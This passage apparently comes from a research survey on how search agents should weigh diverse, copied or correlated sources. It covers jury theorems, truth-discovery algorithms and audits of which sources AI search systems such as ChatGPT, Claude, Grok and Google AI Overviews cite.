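For two pages with similarity c, the eigenvalues are (1 + c)/2 and (1 − c)/2. A and B have a Vendi score of 1.12, so they count as little more than one document. A and C score 1.96, as do A and D. The score measures how different the pages are from each other, so an irrelevant page can raise it as much as a useful one.

Spread can rise while coverage falls, because an answer may need two pages that look very similar. Suppose A reports only the Swedish study's comparison across the whole population, and B only its comparison between siblings. The agent needs both, but they describe the same study in nearly the same words. Replacing B with D raises the Vendi score from 1.12 to 1.96 and cuts subtopic recall from 100% to 50%. Brouillette and colleagues use both kinds of measure to look for this pattern. If the average distance between pages rises and α-nDCG falls,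 the method has produced "spread without coverage".

### Does novelty alone improve the results?

MMR was already more than a decade old when Rodrygo Santos analyzed novelty as a strategy for diversifying web search. Novelty means preferring a page because it differs from those already on the list. In *Explicit web search result diversification*, Santos (2013) called his analysis the first empirical one of this strategy. Santos, Macdonald and Ounis (2012), in *On the role of novelty for search result diversification*, compared novelty with coverage, which means preferring a page because it addresses the parts of the query. They found that novelty alone did not reliably improve on an ordinary ranking.

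MMR usually measures how similar the words of two pages are, whereas the more successful methods used lists of subtopics. To test whether this difference explained MMR's weaker results, the researchers built a version of MMR that compared pages by the subtopics they covered. They did the same for a method based on financial portfolio theory, which treats uncertainty about a page's relevance like the risk of an investment. Neither new version was consistently better than its original. When the researchers gave novelty and coverage methods the same subtopics, the coverage methods consistently did better.

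One reason, a simulation suggested, is that novelty doesn't reward a page for covering several subtopics at once. A medical society's page that discusses both autism and fever might be the best single page for a pregnant woman, but MMR would lower its score for overlapping with A. Combined with coverage, novelty still helped to choose between pages that covered the subtopics about equally well.

Santos and colleagues had a stake in this result because they had invented xQuAD, which relies on coverage. The tests also scored systems on subtopics, which suits methods that target subtopics. But such tests are designed to reward diversity, so they should have favored novelty too, and novelty still gave inconsistent results. The study covered lists of web pages for human readers, so it doesn't show whether diversification improves the answers a language model writes. Other experiments have tested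 that.

### Five things called diversity

People use "diversity" for at least five properties of a set of pages. A set can have one of them and lack the others:

| Diversity of | What differs between the pages | How the set can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Vocabulary and phrasing | Ten outlets paraphrase one press release |
| Subtopic | The part of the question they address | Each part rests on a single unreliable page |
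| Publisher | The organization or person that runs the site | Several sites carry the same copied text |
| Stance | Whether they support or oppose a claim | A weak page appears as the equal of a strong study |
| Independent origin | The data or observations behind them | Separate studies share the same flaw |

MMR, determinantal point processes and the Vendi score mostly measure differences in wording and general topic, because they compare the pages' text or vectors made from it. IA-Select, xQuAD and PM-2 are designed to cover different subtopics. None of the six is designed to ensure that the pages come from different publishers, take different sides or use separate evidence.

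Yang, Dong and colleagues point out in *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) that documents on the same side of a dispute may use different arguments and language. Five articles against euthanasia might discuss religion, medical ethics, disability, elderly patients and the law. MMR could treat them as a varied selection, although a reader would see only one side. To control stance, a system has to use stance balancing, which means classifying each page as for, against or neutral and then setting how many pages to include from each group.

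Sources with different publishers and wording can still share an origin, as the two news articles about the June 2026 sibling study apparently do. Conversely, if research teams in two countries each compared siblings, used the same methods and got the same result, their abstracts might be almost identical, and MMR could drop the second as a repeat. Yet an agent checking whether the first result holds up would find the second study more useful than another news article about the first.

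## When does another source add evidence?

The evidence another source adds depends on how often each source is right and whether the sources tend to make the same mistakes. These two factors also determine whether an agent does better relying on one authoritative source or consulting a varied set.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet considered a group voting on a question that has one right and one wrong answer. Each member has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. The members are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right increases as the group grows, and approaches 1.

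With three sources, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each source is right 70% of the time, this comes to 0.343 + 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five sources the figure is 83.7%, and with eleven it is 92.2%. By the same theorem, adding sources makes the majority less accurate when each source is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five 31.7%. Reading more pages about a popular myth can therefore make an agent's answer worse.

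These figures are averages over all the ways the sources could vote. An agent that has read its sources knows how they voted, so it can calculate the probability for that vote. A source that is right with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p) of being right, or 7/3 for a 70% source. If the two answers were equally likely at the start and the sources are independent, the agent can multiply the odds of the sources that agree. Three 70% sources that agree have odds of (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, so they are right with probability 92.7%.

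### Copied and correlated sources

Now suppose the three sources are news sites that copied one report. They will always agree, and they will be right whenever the report is, which is 70% of the time. An agent that treated them as independent would be 92.7% confident when it should be 70% confident.

Copies can also outvote better evidence. Suppose each independent source is right 70% of the time, and an agent finds five pages, three with the same copied report and two that are independent. The report always has a majority, so voting is right 70% of the time. If the agent counted the report once, it would have three independent sources, and voting would be right 78.4% of the time. False reports that have spread across many sources include a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, *Sailing the Information Ocean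 with Awareness of Currents*). Language models can also treat repetition as corroboration.

Sources can share mistakes without copying each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that people who never communicate can still see the same misleading evidence or use the same faulty method. Two research teams that relied on the Swedish records, for instance, would both miss any acetaminophen use the records left out.

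Shared evidence limits how accurate even a very large group can be. Suppose the available evidence is good on 80% of questions, and each source is right 80% of the time on those. On the other 20%, the evidence is misleading and each source is right only 30% of the time. Each source is then right 70% of the time overall. If their errors were independent, a majority of three such sources would be right 78.4% of the time and a majority of five 83.7%. With the shared evidence, those figures fall to 76.0% and 78.6%. A huge crowd would be right on almost every question with good evidence and wrong on almost every question with misleading evidence, so its accuracy would be about 80%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the idea that huge groups are infallible "untenable" for this kind of reason.

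A simple formula gives the effective number of sources when n of them have errors with correlation r:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula is exact for averages of numerical estimates, such as several studies' estimates of the same risk, if their errors are of similar size and every pair has the same correlation, r. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of the error by n. If the errors are correlated, averaging divides it by a smaller number, n/(1 + (n − 1)r). For yes-or-no claims, the formula is only a rough guide.

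With a correlation of 0.5, ten sources count as about 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred count as 1.98. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) likewise found that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and warned that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly.

### One good source against several weak ones

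Condorcet assumed that everyone in the group is equally accurate, but web pages obviously aren't. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied how a group should decide when its members differ in ability. *Ranking of weighted majority rules* gives their result. The best rule is a weighted vote in which a source with accuracy p has the weight:

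w = log(p/(1 − p))

A source that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, because it's no better than a coin toss. One that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its support for a claim counts against that claim. Berend and Sapir, in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, also give a version of the rule that is easier to use by hand. You multiply together the odds that each source on a side is right, then choose the side with the larger product.

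Suppose one source that is right 90% of the time says that a drug is safe, and three independent sources that are each right 60% of the time say it isn't. The first source has odds of 0.9/0.1 = 9 of being right. Each of the others has odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and their combined odds are 1.5³ = 3.375. The odds that the drug is safe are 9/3.375, or about 2.67 to 1, so the single source has a 73% chance of being right. Its chance falls to 54% against five weak sources and 44% against six.

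| Accuracy of the single source | Weight (natural log) | Independent 60% sources needed to outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 3 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 6 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 8 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 12 |

Giving every source the same weight can make an agent less accurate. If it consults one source that is right 90% of the time and four that are right 60% of the time, and follows the majority, it will be right 78.6% of the time, compared with 90% if it had read only the best source. But if the best source is right only 70% of the time, and three independent 60% sources agree on a different answer, the agent should accept their answer. An agent should therefore rely on the best source when it is much more accurate than the others, and consult more sources when the gap is small and the others are independent.

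Applying the rule requires knowing how accurate a source is on the kind of question being asked and which pages it copied. Web pages don't come with this information.

### Finding copies through shared mistakes

Truth-discovery algorithms try to estimate accuracy from the sources' own claims. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, estimated accuracy and copying together. They began with five sources that disagree about where five computer scientists work:

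| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
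| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

Source 1 is right about everyone. Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, and source 5 added a mistake. A simple vote gives the wrong answer for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy because source 3's errors count three times.

Sources 3, 4 and 5 share mistakes, which is evidence of copying. Good independent sources often agree on the right answer because there is only one, but they seldom make the same mistake because there are many possible wrong answers. If each source has an error rate of ε and there are n equally likely wrong answers, two independent sources give the same right answer with probability (1 − ε)² and the same wrong answer with probability ε²/n.

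In one of their tests, Dong and colleagues assumed that sources are wrong 20% of the time, that each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and that a copier copies 80% of its answers. Two independent sources then give the same wrong answer 0.04% of the time, while a copier and its original do so about 16% of the time. One shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 400. A shared right answer multiplies them by only 1.2, and a disagreement divides them by five.

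The algorithm needs to know which answers are wrong to detect copying, and it needs to know who copied to work out which answers are wrong. It deals with this by repeating four steps:

1. Give every source the same starting accuracy, such as 80%.
2. For each pair of sources, estimate the probability that one copied from the other.
3. Score each answer by adding the weights of the sources that give it, with a discount for sources that probably copied.
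4. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability that its answers are true, then return to step 2. Stop when the accuracies settle.

The weight in step 3 is ln(nA/(1 − A)), where A is the source's estimated accuracy. This is Nitzan and Paroush's weight plus ln n, which allows for n wrong answers instead of one. To see how the discount works, suppose three equally accurate sources give the same answer, and each pair has a 40% chance of being dependent. The first source gets a full vote, the second gets 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68 of a vote, and the third gets 0.68², or 0.46, for a total of 2.14 votes instead of 3.

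For the five computer scientists, a simpler version that accounted only for copying got four right. The full version also got the fifth, correctly placing Carey at UC Irvine. It estimated the sources' accuracies at 97%, 61%, 40%, 40% and 21%, close to the true figures of 100%, 60%, 40%, 40% and 20%. If it had ignored copying, it would have rated sources 3 and 4 the most accurate and increased its confidence in their mistakes.

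Dong and colleagues then tried to work out who wrote the books that 877 bookstores listed on AbeBooks.com, and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Simple voting was right for 71% of them. Weighting stores by accuracy raised this to 79%, discounting copies raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. Counting similar author lists as partial agreement brought the figure to 89%. Voting among only the ten stores that others seemed to copy most was right 58% of the time, so the most influential sources in this market weren't a good guide to the truth.

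In simulations where most sources were copiers, methods that estimated accuracy but ignored copying did worse than simple voting. A site that many others copy appears well supported, so these methods overestimate its accuracy.

The method can't easily detect copying of correct information, so it might count ten accurate rewrites of one press release as ten independent sources. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the factor of 400 falls to about 4. A shared mistake is also weak evidence of copying when many people separately believe the same myth, though one version of the algorithm allows for this. For an agent checking articles about acetaminophen, an unusual shared error, such as the same wrong number of children in the study, would be better evidence of copying than a shared conclusion.

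Sources may also deceive deliberately. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sources, even 1,000 sites that copied everything from one bad source couldn't get a false value accepted. But six sites could get one accepted when they copied only half of their other values from that source and picked the rest at random.

### Knowledge-Based Trust

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) applied truth discovery to much of the web. This was the Google study that found almost no relationship between a site's PageRank and its estimated accuracy. To estimate accuracy, it used 16 programs to extract 2.8 billion simple facts from web pages. Each fact has three parts, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA".

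The extraction programs make many mistakes, and an algorithm that attributed them to the pages would rate good sites as unreliable. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with eight pages and five programs. Four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. But the programs extracted each nationality 12 times, so a simple count ends in a tie.

The method first estimates what each page says, giving more weight to reliable extraction programs, and then estimates which answer is true. If each page has an accuracy of 60% and there are ten possible wrong answers, each page's weight is ln(10 × 0.6/0.4), or about 2.7. "USA" gets four times this weight and "Kenya" gets twice, which gives "USA" a probability of 99.5%. Finally, the method sets each page's accuracy to the average probability of its facts, re-estimates the reliability of the extraction programs,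 and repeats the process. If a page has too few facts to judge, the method can combine it with other pages from the same site.

This produced scores for 119 million pages and 5.6 million sites. The researchers checked 100 sites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a search engine that relied on links could have overlooked most of them. Twelve of the 100 failed this check because too many of their facts were trivial, such as the language of a Hindi film. A site can earn a high score on easy facts without being reliable on hard ones, and "does acetaminophen cause autism?" is much harder than a question about a person's nationality.

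Knowledge-Based Trust also treats pages as independent. Dong and colleagues knew that some sites copy from others, but wrote that detecting copying across billions of sources was still an open problem. If three more pages copied the claim that Obama is Kenyan, there would be five pages for "Kenya" and four for "USA". If every page were still assumed to be 60% accurate, the calculation would give "Kenya" a probability of about 94%. The method might correct this by lowering its accuracy estimates for the "Kenya" pages, but only if those pages got enough other facts wrong.

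### When should agreement among experts count?

Philosophers have asked a similar question about people. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considered a novice who must choose between two disagreeing experts and can't judge their arguments directly. The novice could count how many other experts agree with each. Goldman objected that a guru's view is no more credible for having a thousand followers who believe whatever the guru believes. Likewise, hearing a rumor from a fourth person doesn't make it more credible if all four got it from the same place.

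Goldman supported this with Bayesian reasoning. Suppose experts X and Y both believe a claim. To find how far this should raise the odds that the claim is true, multiply two ratios:

[P(X believes it, if true) / P(X believes it, if false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if true) / P(Y agrees with X, if false)]

If X is right 80% of the time, the first ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. If Y blindly follows X, it always agrees, so the second ratio is 1/1 = 1 and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if it agrees with X 80% of the time regardless of whether X is right. If Y checks X's work, always accepts correct answers and catches half of the mistakes, the second ratio is 1/0.5 = 2, and Y's agreement raises the probability that the claim is true from 80% to 89%. Agreement from an independent expert as good as X would raise it to 94%.

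A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman described two ways this can happen. The second expert might have separate evidence, such as another experiment, or might examine the first expert's reasons critically enough that they could reject a bad argument. When experts disagree, a smaller group can therefore outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent.

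The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing about how experts influence one another may assume that the experts are independent. Goldman replied that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third parties, and that novices can know this. His reply seems even stronger for web pages, because text is easy to copy.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady objected that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey made a more specific objection in 2013, which Barnett's *Belief Dependence* (2019) discusses at length. She argued that copying an answer does add support if the copier first checked the answer, or at least checked that its author is reliable. Blind copying doesn't add support, but Lackey's explanation is that a blind copier is irrational, so she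 sees no need for a special rule about dependence.

Barnett answered with an example in which millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. If they all say that a chicken is male, the probability that it's male is 90%, the same as if only one of them had said so. None of them copied and all of them are rational, yet their agreement counts as one opinion. In Barnett's view, this is because anyone who knew the first person's answer could have predicted the rest.

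Barnett's account also explains Lackey's cases. If a student copies a classmate's answer but might have found a mistake in it, an observer can't be sure in advance that the two will agree, so their agreement is informative. If the student only checked that the classmate was reliable, the student's judgment of the classmate is evidence, but the copied answer adds none.

But a source can be hard to predict and still add no evidence. Barnett imagines a student who rolls a die, copies a classmate's answer on anything but a six, and writes the opposite on a six. Nobody can predict this student's answer with certainty, and it will usually be right if the classmate is reliable. But someone who already knows the classmate's answer learns only how the die landed. A website that rewrites other sites' articles and sometimes garbles them is similar. Its pages will differ from the originals, but an agent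 that has read the originals can learn nothing from the differences.

The same test applies to official bodies. The WHO and the American obstetricians' association have probably read many of the same studies of acetaminophen, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate sets of studies. But if each had its own specialists examine the studies, either could have found a flaw and reached a different conclusion. In that case, their agreement is stronger evidence than two news sites reporting the WHO's statement.

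## Which sources do AI search systems cite?

Whether another source helps depends on how accurate it is and where its evidence came from, so it matters which sources AI search systems pick. The systems' makers publish little about this, so researchers have audited the systems from outside. They have sent thousands of questions or collected past answers, then recorded the links.

### From search results to citations

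Most audits record only the links in the finished answer, but Amani and colleagues could also see the searches behind it. They collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, who had obtained them under European data-protection law. They gave one model from each company 1,000 opening messages from the ChatGPT conversations as prompts. Half of these messages had originally triggered a search. Grok-4.3 searched in response to 766 of them and DeepSeek-v4-flash in response to 584, both between the counts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-chat.

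In the donated conversations, the systems cited only a fraction of what they found:

| System | Search results per answer | Links cited per answer | Share of results cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 28.4 | 4.0 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 16.6 | 3.5 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 40.7 | 0.7 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 14.4 | 4.9 | 34.1% |

An agent that finds forty pages and cites the best four may be choosing carefully, so a low citation rate isn't necessarily bad. Rates also vary within a company. Grok-4.3 cited 25.5% of its results when the researchers replayed the prompts through xAI's programming interface. Within ChatGPT, GPT-4.1 cited 18.6% and the "thinking" version of GPT-5.2 cited 6.0%.

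Measured citation rates also depend on what a company chooses to log. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers from versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar. A typical Sonar answer drew on ten pages and cited five. GPT-4o seemed to cite almost every page it visited, but 7% of its citations pointed to pages missing from its log. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's log left out pages the model read but didn't cite, which would make the calculated citation rate too high.

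Claims supported only by an uncited result aren't much less accurate than claims supported by the link beside them, so the main harm of leaving out a citation is that the reader can't check the claim. Amani and colleagues had a language model score the factuality of individual claims on a five-point scale. In donated ChatGPT answers, claims supported only by an uncited result averaged 3.33, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the link beside them and 2.84 for claims that no retrieved page supported.

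Search didn't always make answers more factual. For the prompts on which each model had chosen to search, the same team reran the model with search turned off and scored both answers. Search raised average factuality from 2.81 to 3.50 for GPT-5.3-chat, from 3.30 to 3.81 for Grok-4.3 and from 2.50 to 3.13 for DeepSeek-v4-flash. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, factuality fell from 3.41 to 3.29, although the answers became more complete. That drop is small and the scoring is rough, since the scoring model came within a point of the human raters' median on only two-thirds of 30 test answers. Claude may also have had less to gain, because it searched on so many prompts that it could probably have answered many of them correctly without searching.

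### How much do the sources overlap with ordinary search?

For *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025), Zhang, Ye and colleagues sent 55,936 queries to six AI engines and to Google and Bing. Most were topics trending in the United States in the summer of 2025, or related questions that Google suggested. Another 2,281 were controversial questions from Quora. The AI engines gave an average of 4.3 links per answer, compared with 10.3 for ordinary search. Grok cited nothing in 82% of its answers, and Gemini in 38%.

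Of all the domains in the study, 37% appeared only in AI answers and 38% appeared in both AI answers and ordinary search results. The 37% comes from comparing six AI engines with only two ordinary ones, so it would probably be high even if each AI engine differed only modestly from Google. It's fairer to compare results for the same query, where Perplexity cited about 41% of the domains on Google's first page, ChatGPT 12% and Grok 5.5%. Even these figures make the AI engines look more different from Google than they are, because an answer that cites three domains can't include all the domains on a page that lists seven.

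Jaccard similarity is a better measure because it allows for the length of both lists:

Jaccard similarity = sources on both lists / sources on either list

Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews (the summaries above those results) and its chatbot model Gemini 2.5 Flash return mostly different sources. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared them using a benchmark of 11,500 queries, 7,439 of which produced sources from all three. Similarity here is the number of links two lists share divided by the number of distinct links in both, so two lists of ten that share three links score 3/17, or about 0.18. That was the average similarity between ordinary results and AI Overviews. Gemini's similarity was 0.16 to ordinary results and 0.11 to AI Overviews.

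On shopping questions, the overlap can be even smaller. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked for 1,000 rankings of products and services, such as the most reliable smartphones. The average similarity between the domains cited and Google's top ten ranged from 0.04 for GPT-4o to 0.15 for Perplexity's Sonar Pro. More than half of GPT-4o's answers shared no domain with Google.

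Randomness explains only part of this. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same query twice, the two sets of links had a similarity of 0.78 for ordinary Google, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. They also compared Google with Bing on 100 queries, using a similarity measure that gives more weight to the top results. Google scored 0.14 with Bing, 0.23 with AI Overviews and 0.21 with Gemini. Switching from Google to Bing would therefore change a person's sources more than switching to Google's AI, so low overlap with Google isn't, on its own, evidence that a language model chooses sources strangely.

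AI Overviews also use pages that few people would reach by scrolling. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI systems with Google's first 100 results on 4,706 queries. On average, 53% of the domains in an AI Overview were outside Google's top 10 and 27% were outside the top 100. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) tested 55,393 trending queries on Google in the spring of 2026 and found that 29.8% of the cited domains weren't on the first page of results. The two studies used different queries, so the lower figure in 2026 doesn't show that AI Overviews have moved closer to ordinary search.

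Drawing on a wider range of sources added little content. Kirsten and colleagues listed the main ideas that came up for each query and found that the AI systems covered an average of 71% to 78% of them, while the titles and extracts of Google's first ten results covered 78%. AI answers and ordinary results differed more in how they handled disagreement. On yes-or-no questions, Google's top ten results all took the same position only 16% of the time, but the AI systems gave a clear yes or no 74% of the time. People who read only the AI answer were therefore less likely to see that sources disagreed.

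### Are the cited sites more popular or less popular?

Two of these audits seem to contradict each other. Amani and colleagues found that the pages agents cite come from more popular domains than the other pages in their search results. But in Zhang and colleagues' data, most AI engines cited less popular domains than Google did.

An agent can cite the more popular sites in its own search results and still cite less popular sites than Google shows, because the two searches return different sites. For example, Google might show three sites ranked 200th, 700th and 3,000th in popularity, while the agent's search returns sites ranked 1,000th, 4,000th and 20,000th. If the agent cites the first two, its citations have a median rank of 2,500. They are more popular than the agent's search results, with a median of 4,000, but less popular than Google's, with a median of 700.

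In the data from Zhang and colleagues, ChatGPT cited sites about as popular as Google's, with a median Tranco rank of 713 compared with 746 for Google (a lower number means a more popular site). The other AI engines' medians ranged from 1,362 for Perplexity to 3,912 for Copilot. But Perplexity and Google's AI Mode (1,809) both cited more popular sites than Bing (2,412), so AI engines' sources look obscure mainly in comparison with Google's. These medians leave out the roughly half of all domains that Tranco doesn't list.

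The size of the gap depends on which links researchers count. Grossman and colleagues found that the 1,000 most popular sites supplied nearly the same share of Google's ordinary results (37.8%) as of the sources in AI Overviews (36.5%). When only the first source listed was counted, the shares were 52.7% and 40.0%. Gemini relied less on popular sites by either count, drawing 27.9% of all its sources and 32.6% of its first-listed sources from them.

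A system can also favor both famous and obscure sites. Kirsten and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that could decide whether to search. Only 81% of the sites it cited were among the top million in Tranco's popularity ranking, compared with 89% for Google. But the cited sites that were in the top million tended to be more popular than Google's, with a median rank of 1,124 compared with 2,352.

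The way agents search probably explains some of the difference from Google. Their queries are usually longer than the two to four words people tend to type, and a detailed query can match a specialist page that a broad one would miss. On the Tylenol question, that page might be an article in an obstetrics journal or a blog by someone selling supplements. Both could have a low popularity rank, so a researcher can't use the rank to judge whether the agent chose well.

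### Favorite sites and the long tail

The most common sources differ by platform. In the search results that Amani and colleagues collected, Reddit and YouTube dominated for ChatGPT and Grok and ranked high for DeepSeek, but neither was among Claude's top ten. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping platform, was prominent only in DeepSeek's results. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* found a similar split by language.

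In that 2026 audit, Chinese AI platforms rarely cited English-language sites other than technical ones such as GitHub. Baijiahao, a publishing platform owned by Baidu, appeared only in the answers of Baidu's own assistant, Wenxin. Google's AI search also favors the company's own sites, though less strongly. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews cite YouTube and other Google sites more often than Google's ordinary search results do.

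Systems also differ in the kinds of pages they cite. On 300 consumer-electronics questions, Chen and colleagues found that social media and forums supplied 34% of Google's results but only 1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's citations. Claude drew 65% of its citations from independent media and review sites. The AI engines also cited newer pages. Among car pages with a date, the median age was 148 days for Claude, 162 for GPT-4o and 493 for Google.

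Researchers often measure concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if every domain gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single domain gets nearly all of them. Zhang and colleagues reported a lower index for all six AI engines than for Google and Bing, but only Gemini and Grok differed significantly from both, and ChatGPT differed significantly only from Google. Xu and colleagues found a larger gap for AI Overviews, whose five most-cited sites received 20.0% of citations, while the top five sites on Google's first page received 47.0% of links.

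Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Rise of AI Search*. They ran 24,000 queries in 243 countries and found that AI search returned significantly fewer little-known sources than ordinary search. Their data came from 2024 and 2025 and covered far more countries, so the two results may reflect different versions of the product as well as different questions. The results may also differ partly because of how concentration is defined. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to four AI engines, which cited a fairly narrow set of domains repeatedly and a large number of others only a few times. Those citations could be called concentrated based on the most-cited domains, or diverse based on the total number of domains.

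News citations are more concentrated. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analyzed 366,087 citations from a website where users compare two AI systems' answers to the same question. News outlets received 32,865 (9%) of them. Among OpenAI's news citations, 22.8% went to Reuters and 12.2% to the Associated Press. The top 20 outlets received 67.3%, compared with 31.9% for Google's models and 28.5% for Perplexity's. Perplexity still had a higher Gini index than Google (0.77 against 0.69) because it cited many more outlets just once or twice. Adding rarely cited outlets can therefore make a system look more concentrated on this measure.

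OpenAI's reliance on two news agencies reduces the risk of counting five copies of one report as five independent sources, since other outlets often republish agency reports. But if an agency's report is wrong, an AI system that rarely looks elsewhere is unlikely to detect the error.

### Are the sources more credible?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI engines were no more credible than ordinary search. Their credibility scores came from Media Bias/Fact Check, which had rated only 9% to 29% of the domains, depending on the engine. A few sites strongly affected the results. Wikipedia, which scored −0.9 on a scale from −10 to 10, made up nearly a third of the rated citations. Gemini relied on it the most and had the lowest average score. Bing had the highest, mainly because 28% of its rated links went to bing.com and 9% to cambridge.org. Readers who think Wikipedia deserves a higher score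 would rank the engines differently.

Researchers also disagree about AI Overviews. Aral and colleagues found significantly more low-credibility sources in AI search than in ordinary search, while Xu and colleagues found the reverse. Xu's team used a scale from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of ratings and gives Reuters 1.000 and Facebook 0.407. The sources in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for those on the first page of results.

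Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their finer scale, since broad categories can put a careful newspaper and a partisan one in the same group. That may be right, but the queries differed too, and about half of Xu's were about sports. Their scale covered only 60% of the AI citations and 49% of the ordinary links. On questions about American politicians, Grossman and colleagues found little difference between AI Overviews, where 11.4% of the rated sources had medium or low credibility, and ordinary Google, where 10.6% did. The figure for Gemini was 15.0%. Together, these studies don't show that AI Overviews cite better or worse sites than Google's first page, but Gemini's sources look somewhat weaker in both studies that tested it.

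A site's average score can also hide the one bad page that matters to an answer. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues searched for the winner, and an AI Overview named Paul. It cited several sources, but only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account reported that Paul had won.

### Political lean

All three companies in Yang's study cited far more left-leaning than right-leaning news outlets:

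| Company | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

Most of the remaining citations went to outlets in the center. The political scores reflect who shares an outlet's articles on Twitter, based on the voter registrations of more than 1.5 million users. An outlet popular with Democrats therefore counts as left-leaning even if the cited article is neutral. The figures show whether the systems cite outlets popular with Democrats or Republicans, but not whether the answers are slanted or wrong.

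Zhang and colleagues found that Google and Bing, like all six AI engines, cited sources that leaned left on average. Aral and colleagues found more right-leaning and centrist sources in AI search than in ordinary search. Both findings can be true, because AI search could lean left overall but less than Google does.

### Do users prefer better sources?

Users on the comparison website could vote for the better of two answers. Yang used 1,534 votes in which both answers cited news to test whether the quality or politics of the sources affected the result. The analysis used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score, s, based on features such as its length and the share of its news citations that go to high-quality outlets. The scores then predict the vote:

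P(user prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Yang estimated how much each feature of an answer adds to its score. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. Longer answers won more often, but neither the quality nor the political lean of the news sources had a statistically significant effect.

Users may still care about source quality. About nine in ten of the rated news citations went to high-quality outlets, so many pairs of answers would have differed little in quality, and a modest preference would have been hard to detect. But if the result holds more widely, a company that trains its system to win such votes has little incentive to improve its sources and some incentive to make its answers longer.

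### Which versions did the audits cover?

These results can go out of date quickly. Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months and found a similarity of only 0.18 between the old and new links in AI Overviews, compared with 0.45 for ordinary Google. Answers can change much faster. An AI Overview's answer to whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre changed from no to yes in five minutes. Zhang's 2025 audit found no citations in most of Grok's answers, but *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* reported citations in all of Grok's answers.

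| Audit | Period | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Aral and colleagues | 2024 and 2025 | Google AI Overviews |
| Strauss and colleagues | March–April 2025 | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Sonar, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro |
| Yang | March–May 2025 | 12 models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google |
| Zhang and colleagues | Summer 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, Sonar, Copilot, Google AI Mode |
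| Kirsten and colleagues | July–September 2025 | GPT-4o (two versions), Gemini 2.5 Flash, Sonar, AI Overviews |
| Grossman and colleagues | December 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AI Overviews |
| Chen and colleagues | Published 2026 | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Sonar Pro |
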